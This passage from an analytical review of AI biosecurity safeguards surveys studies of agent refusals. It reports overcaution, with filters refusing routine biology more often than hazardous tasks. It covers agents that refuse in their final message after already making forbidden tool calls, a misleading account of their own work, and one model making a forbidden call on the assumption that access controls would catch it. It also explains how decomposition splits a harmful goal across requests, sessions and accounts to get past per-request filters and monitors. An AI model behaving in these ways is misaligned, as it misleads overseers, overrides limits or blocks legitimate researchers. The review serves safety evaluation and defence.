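|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 31.4% | 99.4% |
| Anthropic | 24.6% | 100% |
| Google | 3.9% | 97.4% |
| xAI | 0.68% | 0% |

Several of these tasks come from dual-use work, so some of the refusals may have been justified.

The harness affected the refusal rate even when every refusal was a block by the provider's filter. With Claude Opus 5, such blocks ended 17 per cent of runs under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 9 per cent under another harness, Mini-SWE-Agent. A likely reason is that each harness adds its own instructions and takes the agent through different intermediate steps, so the filter receives different text.

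Refusals can also distort measurements of ability. When Wang and colleagues excluded refused attempts, Opus 5 under Claude Code had the best score on *BioSecBench-Function*, 50.3 per cent. When they counted refusals as failures, it scored 42.3 per cent and came second. The effect was larger on one group of 13 tasks. With refusals excluded, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100 per cent on these tasks under PI and 58 per cent under Claude Code. Under PI, the filter had blocked tasks that the model attempted and failed under Claude Code. With refusals counted as failures, the scores were 38 and 36 per cent.

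### Do filters respond to surface wording?

Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on the wording of a request, not the underlying biology. If so, a filter would block legitimate work that contains alarming words and miss hazardous tasks that are blandly worded. They take the correlation of 0.91 as a sign that refusals have a single underlying trigger, the text itself.

The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It shows that, across the 16 pairs, systems that are stricter about routine work also tend to be stricter about hazardous work. Filters that responded only to wording would produce that result, but so would filters that assessed the biology carefully, if the companies had set different thresholds for blocking. The pairs are also not independent, because half of them use Anthropic models, which presumably share much the same filters.

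A better argument is that the agents refused more routine tasks than hazardous ones, whereas a filter that recognised the hazards should have blocked more of the hazardous tasks. The mechanism is also plausible, because a filter that blocks the opening request acts before the agent has analysed anything.

But the specialists designed the tasks so that the more dangerous ones had the less alarming wording. The results show that filters do badly in such cases, but not how common the cases are. Someone planning real harm may well use alarming words, and a filter that responds to wording would then work better than it did here. The two sets of tasks also differ in subject and in the kind of work requested, whereas Weidener and colleagues' prompts are matched task for task. Isolating the effect of wording would require giving agents the same task in both alarming and neutral language.

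The explanation is also hard to test. The strictest pair refused 62 per cent of the hazardous tasks, although the task writers had avoided obvious warning words. Wintermute and colleagues suggest that the filters reacted to ordinary technical terms with dual-use associations. That may be right, but it is hard to say what result would have counted against a theory that attributes refusals to alarming words in one set of tasks and to ordinary technical terms in the other.

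Other evidence is mixed. Weidener and colleagues checked that the risk level of their matched prompts could not be predicted from length or technical vocabulary, yet changing only the protein sharply raised Claude Opus 4.6's refusal rate. Because the prompts name the protein, the model could be refusing based on a list of forbidden names or on some understanding of what the protein does.

Wording probably matters a good deal to whether a model refuses, but *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' biological skills, includes a result that counts against keywords as the whole explanation. The benchmark worded one task to hide a malicious purpose, yet three models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused every attempt at it, and a fourth refused over 90 per cent. Either the models or their providers' filters must have detected more than openly alarming words. The blog post on bede.im describes another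 case that keywords do not easily explain, in which Claude Opus refused an elementary question about DNA and, in the same week, freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

Wintermute and colleagues hold that a developer could reasonably choose any policy from open access to refusing all biology, and that the right level of strictness depends on who the users are and what other protections exist. They therefore do not treat every refusal of a routine task as a mistake, and a refusal rate of 74 per cent on these tasks measures strictness rather than error. Even so, hardly any developer would choose a policy that refuses published research more often than concealed hazards.

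The team also has a stake in the result, since its members come mainly from American Wetware and LatchBio, two biotechnology companies that want agents to do this kind of work. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware says his "daily experience is one of frustration" when using frontier AI for bioengineering. The measurements could still be accurate, but the refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of routine tasks, and access to the full set is restricted.

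### When agents judge a task instead of doing it

In a separate condition, Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to decide whether a task should go ahead. They told the agents that the task might or might not raise a biosecurity concern. The agents had to answer "accept" or "refuse" and choose their reasons from a fixed list. A refusal of a hazardous task counted as correct only if at least one of the agent's reasons matched one that a human reviewer had assigned.

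Provider filters also blocked many of these requests. With GPT-5.5 under PI, 60 per cent of routine tasks ended in refusal, with the provider blocking 40 per cent and the model refusing 20 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6 per cent of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13 per cent when simply told to do the work. With three attempts at each of 46 tasks, that is a gain of two to nine runs out of 138. The team calls these estimates preliminary but takes them as a sign that agents reasoning about the biology could find hazards that filters miss.

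The same figures could also mean that an agent told to look for danger becomes more suspicious of everything without getting better at telling hazardous tasks from routine ones. GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks rose from about 4 per cent to 20 per cent, a bigger increase than on hazardous tasks. Ordinary users also do not warn agents to look for danger.

A later test more strongly supports the idea that a model can itself tell hazardous tasks from routine ones. LatchBio ran the benchmark on an updated version of xAI's Grok 4.6, which refused more than half of the hazardous tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones in every harness tried. No other model LatchBio had tested did both. Nearly all the refusals came from the model rather than from provider blocks, and earlier versions of Grok 4.6 had done considerably worse. This result weakens any claim that refusals in general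 depend on surface wording, although a model that scored just above half would still fail to refuse nearly half of the hazardous tasks.

### Refusing every part of a protein-design job

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents use specialised protein-design software, and also records refusals. It divides a dual-use design job with a hazardous goal into one planning task and eight tasks that carry out the plan. In the 2025 workshop version, three of six models refused every task. By September 2026 the team had tested 15 models, and seven, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, refused all ten attempts at each of the nine tasks. Cai and colleagues attribute these refusals to content filtering.

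Weidener and colleagues cite the earlier result as a case of models stalling a research pipeline, but refusing was arguably the right response given the goal of the job. Seven models refused 90 attempts out of 90, although the nine tasks called for different kinds of work. This suggests that the filters responded more to the subject of the job than to what each task required. *ABLE* has no harmless version of the job, so it cannot show whether these models would also have refused ordinary protein design.

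Not every model was so consistent: another refused none of its ten attempts at some tasks and seven of ten at others.

### The missing chat condition

Neither *BioSecBench-Refusal* nor *ABLE* gave the same tasks to the same models in an ordinary chat, so their results cannot show whether working as an agent makes a model more or less likely to refuse. Refusal rates on their routine tasks were higher than in BioTIER, where most models rarely refused harmless questions. The subject matter alone could explain the difference, because the routine agent tasks are much closer to the boundary of acceptable risk.

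Running a model in two harnesses compares two agents but doesn't measure how the model behaves in chat. For chemistry, *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) compared the same models with and without a harness. It found that some harnesses made some models more likely to comply with plainly harmful requests, while others made little difference.

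## Experiments comparing the same request in chat and with tools

Since 2024, several teams have tested whether tools make a model more likely to help with harmful requests. They give the same model the same requests in an ordinary chat and with tools, then compare how often it refuses. In most of these experiments, the models refused less often with tools, but the requests mainly concerned fraud, private data and cybercrime, not weapons.

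Such a gap may arise because refusal training has mainly taught models to decline in writing. An agent acts by producing a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its settings. A model could learn to write a refusal without learning to withhold the tool call.

### The first comparisons

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the earliest comparisons. The team, mainly from the company Gray Swan AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, wrote 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Most tasks require the agent to use several tools in a sensible order. The tools are imitations, so an agent that complies does no real damage.

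For an appendix, the team rewrote some of the tasks so that they needed only a written answer, and gave them to four models without tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7 per cent of the chat versions and 50.0 per cent of the agent versions. Three Claude models also refused more often in chat, each by about 7 percentage points.

The Claude results are weaker evidence than they look. The appendix describes 76 tasks, but the published percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 44, and a gap of 7 percentage points would then be about three requests. The comparison also leaves out terrorism and violence, the two categories that best fit a request about a weapon.

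*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) found a far larger gap. The team paired 100 harmful chat requests with versions for an agent that controls a web browser. If the chat version asked for a plan, for instance, the browser version asked the agent to email or post it. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12 per cent of the requests in chat and 74 per cent as a browser agent. Agents built on the seven other models attempted fewer. The team also added details to the browser versions, such as a recipient's address, so that the agent could finish without asking questions. This more specific wording may account for some of the rise.

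*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) lists two more such results. A web agent did not refuse 46.6 per cent of malicious tasks, all of which the underlying model had refused in chat. In another study, attempts to obtain malicious code succeeded 1.6 times as often when a model was turned into a coding agent.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent can also decline a request in its final message after already carrying it out in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often this happens. In February 2026 they tested six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 runs. The models worked as agents in six simulated workplaces, in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. One program checked each tool call against a list of forbidden actions, and another searched the agent's final message for refusal language. The published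 design has no chat condition, although later papers cite the work as a comparison of chat with tool use.

All six models sometimes refused in words but made a forbidden call in the same run. Even when standing instructions told the agent to check that each action was authorised, this happened in 219 harmful runs, or about one in twenty. Under instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79 per cent). For Claude the share was 7 per cent. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent declined in its last message to submit spam it had already submitted. A tester who read only the final messages would have scored all of these runs as refusals.

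How much a late refusal matters depends on what the agent did first. In four of the six fields, Cartagena and Teixeira counted any call to a tool that held sensitive data as forbidden, so an agent that opened a record, recognised it as private and declined to pass it on would count as having refused in words but acted anyway. They argue that exploration is unlikely to explain most of the 219 runs, because 167 of them contained exactly one forbidden call. But an agent that looked once, noticed the problem and stopped would also make one call and then refuse.

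In biological research, reading a file often isn't a breach in the way that reading patient records is, because an agent may have to open the file before it can recognise a hazard, as in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. A refusal after the agent has read the data could therefore mean that the safeguard worked as intended.

The same experiment suggests that models avoided forbidden tool calls mostly by not starting the task. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80 per cent of harmful runs, compared with 21 to 33 per cent for the other five models. But Claude was also much less likely to begin a harmful task, and made no tool calls of any kind in 74 per cent of those runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, Claude was hardly more careful than the others, and the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11 to 24 per cent.

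Only two of the seven harmful scenarios in each field made the request without a jailbreak, so these rates probably overstate how often the models would comply with someone who simply asked. Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software that blocked forbidden tool calls before they took effect. The models attempted these calls about as often as without it, but private data appeared in their answers less often. Such software can therefore limit the damage even if it doesn't change what the models attempt.

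### Conditioned divergence

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) compared chat with tool use in five open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers wrote harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each with a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as changing a record without the required approval.

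Their main measure is conditioned divergence, which is the share of requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe tool call when the model has tools:

*conditioned divergence* = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call ÷ requests refused in chat

One model received 384 harmful requests and refused 75.3 per cent of them in chat, which is about 289. Of those 289, 51.9 per cent, or about 150, led to an unsafe call once the model had tools. Its conditioned divergence was therefore 0.519. The model made unsafe calls on 54.4 per cent of all 384 requests, which makes it possible to work out the rest of the table:

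| | Unsafe tool call | No unsafe tool call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in chat | 150 | 139 | 289 |
| Not refused in chat | 59 | 36 | 95 |
| Total | 209 | 175 | 384 |

For this model, a refusal in chat was a poor guide to what would happen with tools. Requests it had refused in chat led to unsafe tool calls 52 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for requests it had not refused. In the other four models, the rate for refused requests (the conditioned divergence) ranged from 10 to 29 per cent, and the rate for requests they had not refused ranged from 14 to 48 per cent. Chat refusals therefore helped to predict every model's behaviour with tools, but less than a developer would want.

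The measure is biased because it counts refusals that disappear when the model gets tools but not refusals that appear. In the table, 36 requests showed the opposite pattern, with no refusal in chat and no unsafe call with tools. For three of the five models, unsafe tool calls were rarer overall (11 to 35 per cent of requests) than failures to refuse in chat (33 to 57 per cent).

This does not show that those three models are safer as agents. A model may make no unsafe calls because it seldom uses tools. One of the three called a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe, and it used tools on only 40 per cent of harmless requests. A model can also write a harmful answer without calling a tool, which this scoring would miss. The result does mean that a high conditioned divergence does not by itself prove that a model does more harm with tools than without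 them.

The chat and agent prompts also differ in wording. The chat prompts do not mention tools, while the agent prompts ask for particular tools by name. Models' refusals vary with wording, so two differently worded chat prompts would probably also produce some divergence, and the measure does not subtract it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording that goes with them. However, added pressure was not the main cause of the divergence. It raised conditioned divergence by 14 points in one model and 6 in another, made no difference in two others, and slightly lowered it in the fifth.

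### Adding tools one step at a time

In September 2026, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues controlled the wording better in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They used Andriushchenko and colleagues' tasks, kept the text of each request unchanged, and varied only the instructions and tools around it. They tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and averaged the results over three phrasings of each instruction.

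The researchers moved from chat to agent in steps. They first gave the model the request in an ordinary chat, and then with general instructions that described the model as an agent but provided no tools. Next, they made the tools visible but told the model to answer in prose. They ran this condition in two forms, because the agent instructions told the model to make tool calls, which conflicted with telling it to answer in prose. Finally, they told the model to use the tools.

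| What the model received | Average refusal rate | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, no tools | 92.2% | 72.5–99.8% |
| Agent instructions, no tools | 94.3% | 80.6–99.0% |
| Visible tools, answer in prose, conflicting order removed | 76.5% | 55.1–88.9% |
| Visible tools, answer in prose, conflicting order kept | 68.9% | 39.5–85.0% |
| Visible tools, instruction to act | 53.0% | 9.6–79.4% |

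Describing the model as an agent made little difference to refusal rates. Showing it the tools lowered them, and instructing it to act lowered them further. Between ordinary chat and the instruction to act, refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Seven of the eight models refused at least 89 per cent of the requests in chat, so a chat-only test would have shown little difference between them. A smaller test with requests to disclose private information showed a similar pattern.

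The scoring method changes at the same step where refusals begin to fall. Another language model judged the written answers given without tools, while a program scored the runs with tools by looking for calls to the tools that the task required. This change could make refusals seem either rarer or more common than they were. A model that ran a harmless search but would have declined the next step could count as complying, and a model that gave harmful advice in prose but called no tools could count as refusing.

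The chat condition has its own problem because Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote these requests for agents, and a model without tools cannot carry them out. Its refusals therefore don't prevent any task it could otherwise have completed, and a judge might mistake a statement that it cannot send email for a refusal on principle.

Rodríguez and colleagues accept that differences in wording and scoring may account for part of the gap. Those differences cannot easily explain the overall fall, since models told to act called the required tools for nearly half of the harmful requests on average. It is less certain how much of the fall comes from seeing the tools and how much from being told to use them. A model told to answer in prose may make no tool call simply because it is following that instruction.

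### What changes inside the model

One possible explanation is that tools distract a model, so it no longer recognises a harmful request. Researchers can check this with open-weight models because they can read the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

They record those numbers for many harmful requests and many harmless ones, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, called a direction, is the pattern of differences between the two groups, and the strength of that pattern in a new request gives a single score. A harm direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a refusal direction separates cases in which the model refuses from cases in which it complies. Both are patterns in the recorded numbers, not switches or separate parts of the model.

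Rodríguez and colleagues calculated a harm direction from chat requests and used it to score requests with tools. It scored a harmful request above a harmless one 76 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Harmful requests could still be distinguished quite well using the models' internal numbers, even where the models complied.

The harm score at which refusals became common was higher with tools than in chat for all eight models. In chat, most models refused even requests with fairly low scores. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools. The gap was narrower for the requests with the highest scores.

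Gupta and colleagues measured what they call a refusal direction. Its score dropped in four of their five models when tools were present, as if the signal itself had weakened. In all five, lower scores went with unsafe tool calls. This seems to differ from the previous finding, but Gupta and colleagues calculated their refusal direction by comparing harmful with harmless requests, which is how Rodríguez and colleagues calculated a harm direction.

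Both results can be true, because tools could lower the scores of harmful and harmless requests alike and still leave the harmful ones higher. Rodríguez and colleagues found that tools shifted the scores along the harm direction, but no more than along random directions. Some of the drop that Gupta and colleagues saw may therefore be a side effect of the changed prompt and have little to do with harm.

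The weaker signal does not fully explain the gap. Gupta and colleagues restored it to its level in chat, which prevented only 13 to 34 per cent of unsafe tool calls in four of the models. It prevented 90 per cent in the fifth, but almost entirely by stopping the model from using tools at all. Neither team can say which stage of training produces the gap, so it is hard to know where a developer should intervene.

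### Evidence that refusals can carry over

In October 2026, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy tested whether training models to refuse in writing also makes them refuse in action (*Before Retrieval Begins*, 2026). They gave small open-weight models a harmful request, a web address and a tool for fetching the page, and recorded whether each model used the tool. They then trained models to refuse in plain text. In three combinations of model and training method, the models made fewer harmful tool calls and still used the tool for harmless requests. Some harmful calls remained, and the size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers ran the training only once for each combination. The results are still good evidence that training on text can influence actions.

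Safety instructions help more consistently. When Cartagena and Teixeira told agents to check that each action was authorised, the share of harmful runs without a forbidden call rose from 80 to 95 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 31 to 73 per cent for GPT-5.2. The other four models also improved. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, similar instructions lowered conditioned divergence in all five models, in one case from 0.25 to 0.03. Nawal and colleagues found that harmful tool use fell by an average of 14.2 points across six models when they received safety warnings.

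The improvement from safety instructions varies a good deal. The model in the worked example still had a conditioned divergence of 0.39 with them, and between 6 and 72 per cent of harmful requests still led to a tool call under the strongest warnings that Nawal and colleagues tried. A company can build safety instructions into its own product, but someone who writes their own harness can leave them out.

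Developers can also train and test agents directly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handles harmful requests in agentic settings, such as planning a violent attack or committing fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI modelled the test conversations on difficult cases from real use, and in some of them the model can act through outside services connected to the chat. Because the tests also score actions, they would still detect a harmful action if the model refused afterwards.

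This is the most relevant result for current commercial models, and attack planning is closer to weapons than anything in the academic experiments. However, it compares two models working as agents, not one model with and without tools, so GPT-6 Astra may be safer than its predecessor and still refuse less reliably with tools than in chat.

### How far the findings apply to weapons

The experiments suggest that tools can weaken refusals. All eight models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested refused less when they had tools and an instruction to use them, and the older comparisons had mostly similar results. These experiments provide only indirect evidence about whether the leading models become more willing to help with biological or chemical weapons when given tools.

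The subjects tested are one reason for caution in applying these results to biological and chemical weapons. Kumar and colleagues chose categories of harmful content that were closely related to online activity. The pharmaceutical tasks in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment involve patient records and regulatory documents, not making drugs or toxins. Developers have put far more effort into training models to refuse requests about weapons than requests to change a student's grade. They also run dedicated filters for biology, which the open-weight models in these experiments lacked. A large gap between chat and tool use on lightly protected subjects could therefore shrink or disappear on the most heavily protected ones.

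If models with tools refuse only requests with a high harm score, as the finding about thresholds suggests, they should still refuse an open request for a catastrophic weapon. They would be more likely to help with dual-use requests, which look less harmful. This is an extrapolation from requests about fraud and harassment, but it would be worth testing.

The tested models also differ from the best agents now on sale. The two early comparisons used commercial models from 2024 or earlier, and the later comparisons with a chat condition used open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. Model size alone doesn't reliably predict how larger models would behave. Rodríguez and colleagues tested three model families at two sizes. Adding tools reduced refusals less in the larger model in one family, but more in the other two.

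Reasoning could matter more than model size. Rodríguez and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could, but current agents often reason before acting. An earlier result suggests that this helps. When Andriushchenko and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason before each action, its refusal rate on agent tasks rose from about 49 to 62 per cent. But in the runs that Cartagena and Teixeira examined, Claude sometimes identified a request as an attempt at manipulation and still made the forbidden call, on the grounds that the system's access controls would stop anything improper.

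Such an experiment would also be harder to score. A program can detect that an agent has transferred money without approval, because the tool call itself is the harm. An agent working on a biological task might search the literature, open a data file and run an analysis, all of which legitimate scientists do every day. An expert would have to judge what the agent had found or calculated, as well as which tools it had used, and read its answer even when it had used none. One of the models that Nawal and colleagues tested fetched the page for only 8 per cent of harmful requests, but gave a harmful answer to 67 per cent, mostly from what it had learned in training.

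In chemistry, Lee and colleagues found mixed results across harnesses and models, which is a reason not to apply any single figure to agents in general. *Deep Research Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) reported that agents built to research and write long reports could answer harmful questions, including some about biosecurity, that their underlying models refused in chat.

A more decisive experiment would give current models the same biological and chemical requests under three conditions: chat alone, visible tools, and visible tools with an instruction to use them. It would also include harmless versions of the requests. It would record model refusals separately from provider blocks, because a filter that reads tool calls could hide a fall in the model's own refusals. Repeating each chat request several times would show how much refusals vary when the setting stays the same. The results would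 still apply only to requests that reveal their purpose, and not to decomposition, in which a task is split into requests that don't individually reveal it.

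## Why harmless-looking steps are hard to judge one at a time

Decomposition means splitting a harmful goal into several requests that each look harmless, then combining the answers. Refusal training and filters mostly judge one request or one answer at a time. The theory of decomposition concerns what these judgments can guarantee, even if all of them are correct.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formal definition. Let *h* be the goal and *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₖ the requests. The requests are a decomposition of *h* if:

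- *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₖ together accomplish *h*, and
- no single *q*ᵢ accomplishes *h*.

The definition covers only what the requests achieve. A request can fall well short of the goal and still look suspicious, so someone who wants to avoid detection must also choose requests that a monitor will not flag. Honest projects also involve separate requests that each fall short of the goal. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person with a robotics project who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration.

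### A secret number, one remainder at a time

A puzzle shows why steps are hard to judge one at a time. A guard knows a secret whole number from 0 to 59 and must not reveal it. The guard may answer arithmetic questions about the number, provided that each answer, taken alone, leaves at least ten possibilities. A visitor asks for the remainder when the number is divided by 5, then by 4, then by 3. Each answer is allowed because it leaves at least 12 possibilities by itself, but the three answers together identify the number.

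| Divide by | Remainder | Numbers that fit this answer alone | Numbers that fit all answers so far | Information in this answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 2.3 bits |
| 4 | 3 | 15 | 3 (7, 27 and 47) | 2.0 bits |
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 1 (47) | 1.6 bits |

Each answer obeys the guard's rule, but the three together reveal the number. The leak can't be attributed to any one question, because the visitor could have asked them in any order. A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of possibilities. Picking one number out of 60 takes 5.9 bits, and the three answers together provide exactly that amount.

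A stricter rule only delays the result. If the guard answered only yes-or-no questions that each ruled out about half of the remaining numbers, six answers would still reveal the secret. The guard's mistake is to limit what each answer reveals instead of what all the answers reveal together.

### What a limit on each answer can guarantee

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument about language models in *LLM Censorship*. They treat a filter as a rule that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. A forbidden text can consist of permitted parts plus a structure, meaning the knowledge of how the parts fit together. If a person obtains each part in a separate conversation, the filter has no access to the other parts or the structure. The person can then end up with the whole text even if the filter applies its rule perfectly. Glukhov and colleagues conclude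 that defending against this is "in most cases futile".

They also argue that some single outputs are impossible to judge reliably. They cite Rice's theorem, a 1953 result showing that no procedure can decide whether the behaviour of every possible computer program falls into a forbidden class. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem is also about programs, so it has little bearing on biology questions asked in plain English.

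Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, turned the argument about parts into mathematics. They describe an "inferential adversary", who wants to learn a forbidden answer and does not care which outputs reveal it. Blocking forbidden outputs therefore isn't enough. Their measure of a leak is the average amount by which the model's replies raise the adversary's confidence in a forbidden answer. Suppose a filter keeps the leak from any one reply below a limit ε. For *k* replies, they give the bound

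total leak ≤ *k*ε + *D*

where *D* measures how far the replies depend on one another in ways that the secret itself does not explain. In the puzzle *D* is zero, because the secret number fully determines each remainder.

*D* can also be the whole leak. Suppose the guard picks a random number from 0 to 59 and writes it on a slip of paper. The guard then adds the secret to that number, subtracting 60 if the sum is 60 or more, and writes the result on a second slip. Either slip alone reveals nothing about the secret, but anyone with both can find it by subtraction. Separate conversations with a language model would rarely share hidden randomness like this, and *D* is zero if the replies are independent once the secret is fixed.

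Even when *D* is zero, the bound can fail if only some of the possible answers count as forbidden. It holds if all of them do, as in the puzzle. Take ten cards: four red circles, four blue stars, one blue circle and one red star. Someone draws a card, and the only forbidden knowledge is that it is the red star. Learning that the card is red raises the chance of a red star from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5, and so does learning that it is a star. Learning both makes the red star certain. On the measure that Glukhov and colleagues use, each answer leaks 0.1 bits on average, but the pair leaks 0.33 bits, more than the 0.2 that the bound allows. A limit on each answer can therefore protect even less than the theorem guarantees.

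### The cost of limiting the leak

The simplest way to enforce a limit on leaked information is to withhold some answers at random. Glukhov and colleagues describe a filter that returns the real answer with probability ε/*L*, where ε is the limit and *L* is the leak from the most revealing question. Otherwise, the filter returns an empty reply.

If the guard wants visitors to learn no more than one bit in total and expects three questions, each answer may leak a third of a bit. The most revealing question leaks 2.3 bits, so the guard can give a real answer only about 14 per cent of the time. If the guard has to allow for 30 questions, this falls to 1.4 per cent. An honest visitor who needs only the remainder after division by 5 is refused as often as a spy.

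Glukhov and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much an honest user can learn through any filter that keeps to the limit, however well designed. The bound is ε plus two other amounts: how much of the honest question would still be open to someone who already knew the forbidden answer, and how much the reply reveals about permitted answers. The bound is therefore high when the honest question has little to do with the forbidden one. When the forbidden answer would settle the honest question, as the secret number settles its remainder, the first amount is zero and the honest user may learn almost nothing. This would mainly hinder dual-use research, where legitimate and harmful questions overlap most.

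These results show that a trade-off exists, but not how large it is for biology or chemistry. To calculate *L*, a provider would need a list of forbidden questions and a description of what every likely attacker already believes, and nobody has either. The proofs also assume that an empty reply reveals nothing and is useless to an honest user, whereas a real model can give a safe, general answer that still helps.

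### What the argument takes for granted

The visitor in the puzzle knew which questions to ask. Asking for the remainders after division by 2, 4 and 6 would also have produced three answers, but would have left five possible numbers. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) accept in *Position*, their revised paper, that a person must know both the structure and the right requests, and that this can be a strong assumption. Their example is a model that supplies single letters of the alphabet. Any text consists of letters, but only someone who already knows the text can put the letters in order.

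This matters for companies' capability levels because High and CB-1 both concern people with only basic technical training. Someone who can divide a difficult scientific project into sensible questions and recognise wrong answers already has more than basic skills, so decomposition would be most useful to people with partial expertise. A beginner could also ask the model for the plan, but that would be one more request to judge, and probably a more revealing one.

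The model must also have the missing pieces. Liao and colleagues prove a theorem about this. Let *R* be the probability that the combined answers of a real model achieve the forbidden goal. Let *R*\* be the same probability for an ideal model that perfectly reproduces the patterns in its training data. If the real model falls short of the ideal by an amount Δ on each of *k* questions, then

|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2)

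As a model improves, Δ shrinks and the model's risk must move closer to *R*\*, the ideal model's risk. Improvement can therefore make a model more dangerous if the ideal model's answers would combine into something forbidden. If they would not, *R*\* is zero and a better model is not more dangerous in this respect.

The theorem's bound is probably too loose to be of much use for real models, because Δ is the total shortfall over a whole answer. For five answers of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), a shortfall of only 0.01 per token makes Δ equal to 5 and the bound about 3.5. That bound is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

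The argument is also weaker if the parts carry some sign of their purpose. No part achieves the goal alone, but each may be slightly more common among people who have that goal. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 100,000 means harm, and that those users are ten times as likely as everyone else to make a certain request. A person who makes it still has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of meaning harm, so a filter that blocked the request would block almost only honest users. If the same person makes five requests of this kind, and each counts as independent evidence, the chance rises to about even, which can justify a closer look even though no single request justified a refusal.

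The puzzle is a poor model of a weapon because solving it requires only knowing the number, while making a weapon also requires materials and laboratory skill, which text does not supply. The number of bits leaked therefore does not measure uplift, though the information could still matter a great deal to someone who already has the materials and skill.

### A monitor that remembers

The most direct response is to judge all the answers a visitor receives together. If the guard writes down each answer and applies the ten-number rule to the whole set, the visitor can get only one remainder, because any two would leave at most five possibilities. A monitor that judges a series of requests together like this is called a stateful monitor.

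The proofs do not rule this out. In *Position*, Glukhov and colleagues say that they studied the worst case and did not consider "global" methods, which draw on several sources of information. They expect such methods to remain vulnerable to decomposition, but that vulnerability depends on a person getting the parts from places the monitor cannot connect.

A stateful monitor has to know which requests belong together. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a monitor that can group all the requests for one task can stop it. If the monitor cannot link them, stronger protection may mean blocking more legitimate users. The guard faces the same tradeoff if visitors are anonymous. Treating them all as one person protects the number, but then the guard must refuse everyone after the first visitor who asks for a remainder.

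*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) states that its defence requires the provider to link activity across sessions to a stable identity, such as an account. It cites a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted as evidence that action against accounts can work in practice, even when each request looks plausible by itself. The theory therefore supports the conclusion that judging single outputs cannot guarantee safety, but not that defence is futile. How much it helps to judge a series of requests together depends on how much of the series the provider can see.

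### Why agents cut both ways

An agent may see much more of the goal than a chat model does. Someone using a chat model can ask for one piece and do the planning and combining themselves. To have an agent do the whole job, they must tell it the goal, or enough of it to plan from, and the agent can then refuse. If they split the job into several requests within one session, the model can usually still see the earlier requests, files and results. The agent may still miss the overall goal, and in the decomposition attacks that Pramod and colleagues describe, it completes the task without recognising it. But if an agent combines the results, the combination is in its record and a filter can read it, whereas a chat user may combine them only in their head.

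Monitors are generally good at spotting misuse within a single agent's context but have more difficulty when someone spreads the work over several accounts, according to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026).

But seeing the overall goal prevents harm only if the model then refuses, and comparisons of chat with tool use suggest that some models refuse less readily when they can act. Agents also weaken the argument that a person must know what to ask, because someone who could not plan the work or combine the results might leave both to the agent. The safeguard against this is the agent's refusal of the overall goal, so failing to refuse that goal is more serious than failing to refuse one step.

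Agents can also divide work among themselves, usually for ordinary reasons such as speed. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can delegate by default. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) points out that once agents split the work, no single agent has the full context. An agent given one small part of the work is in much the same position as a chat model asked for one piece of a task.

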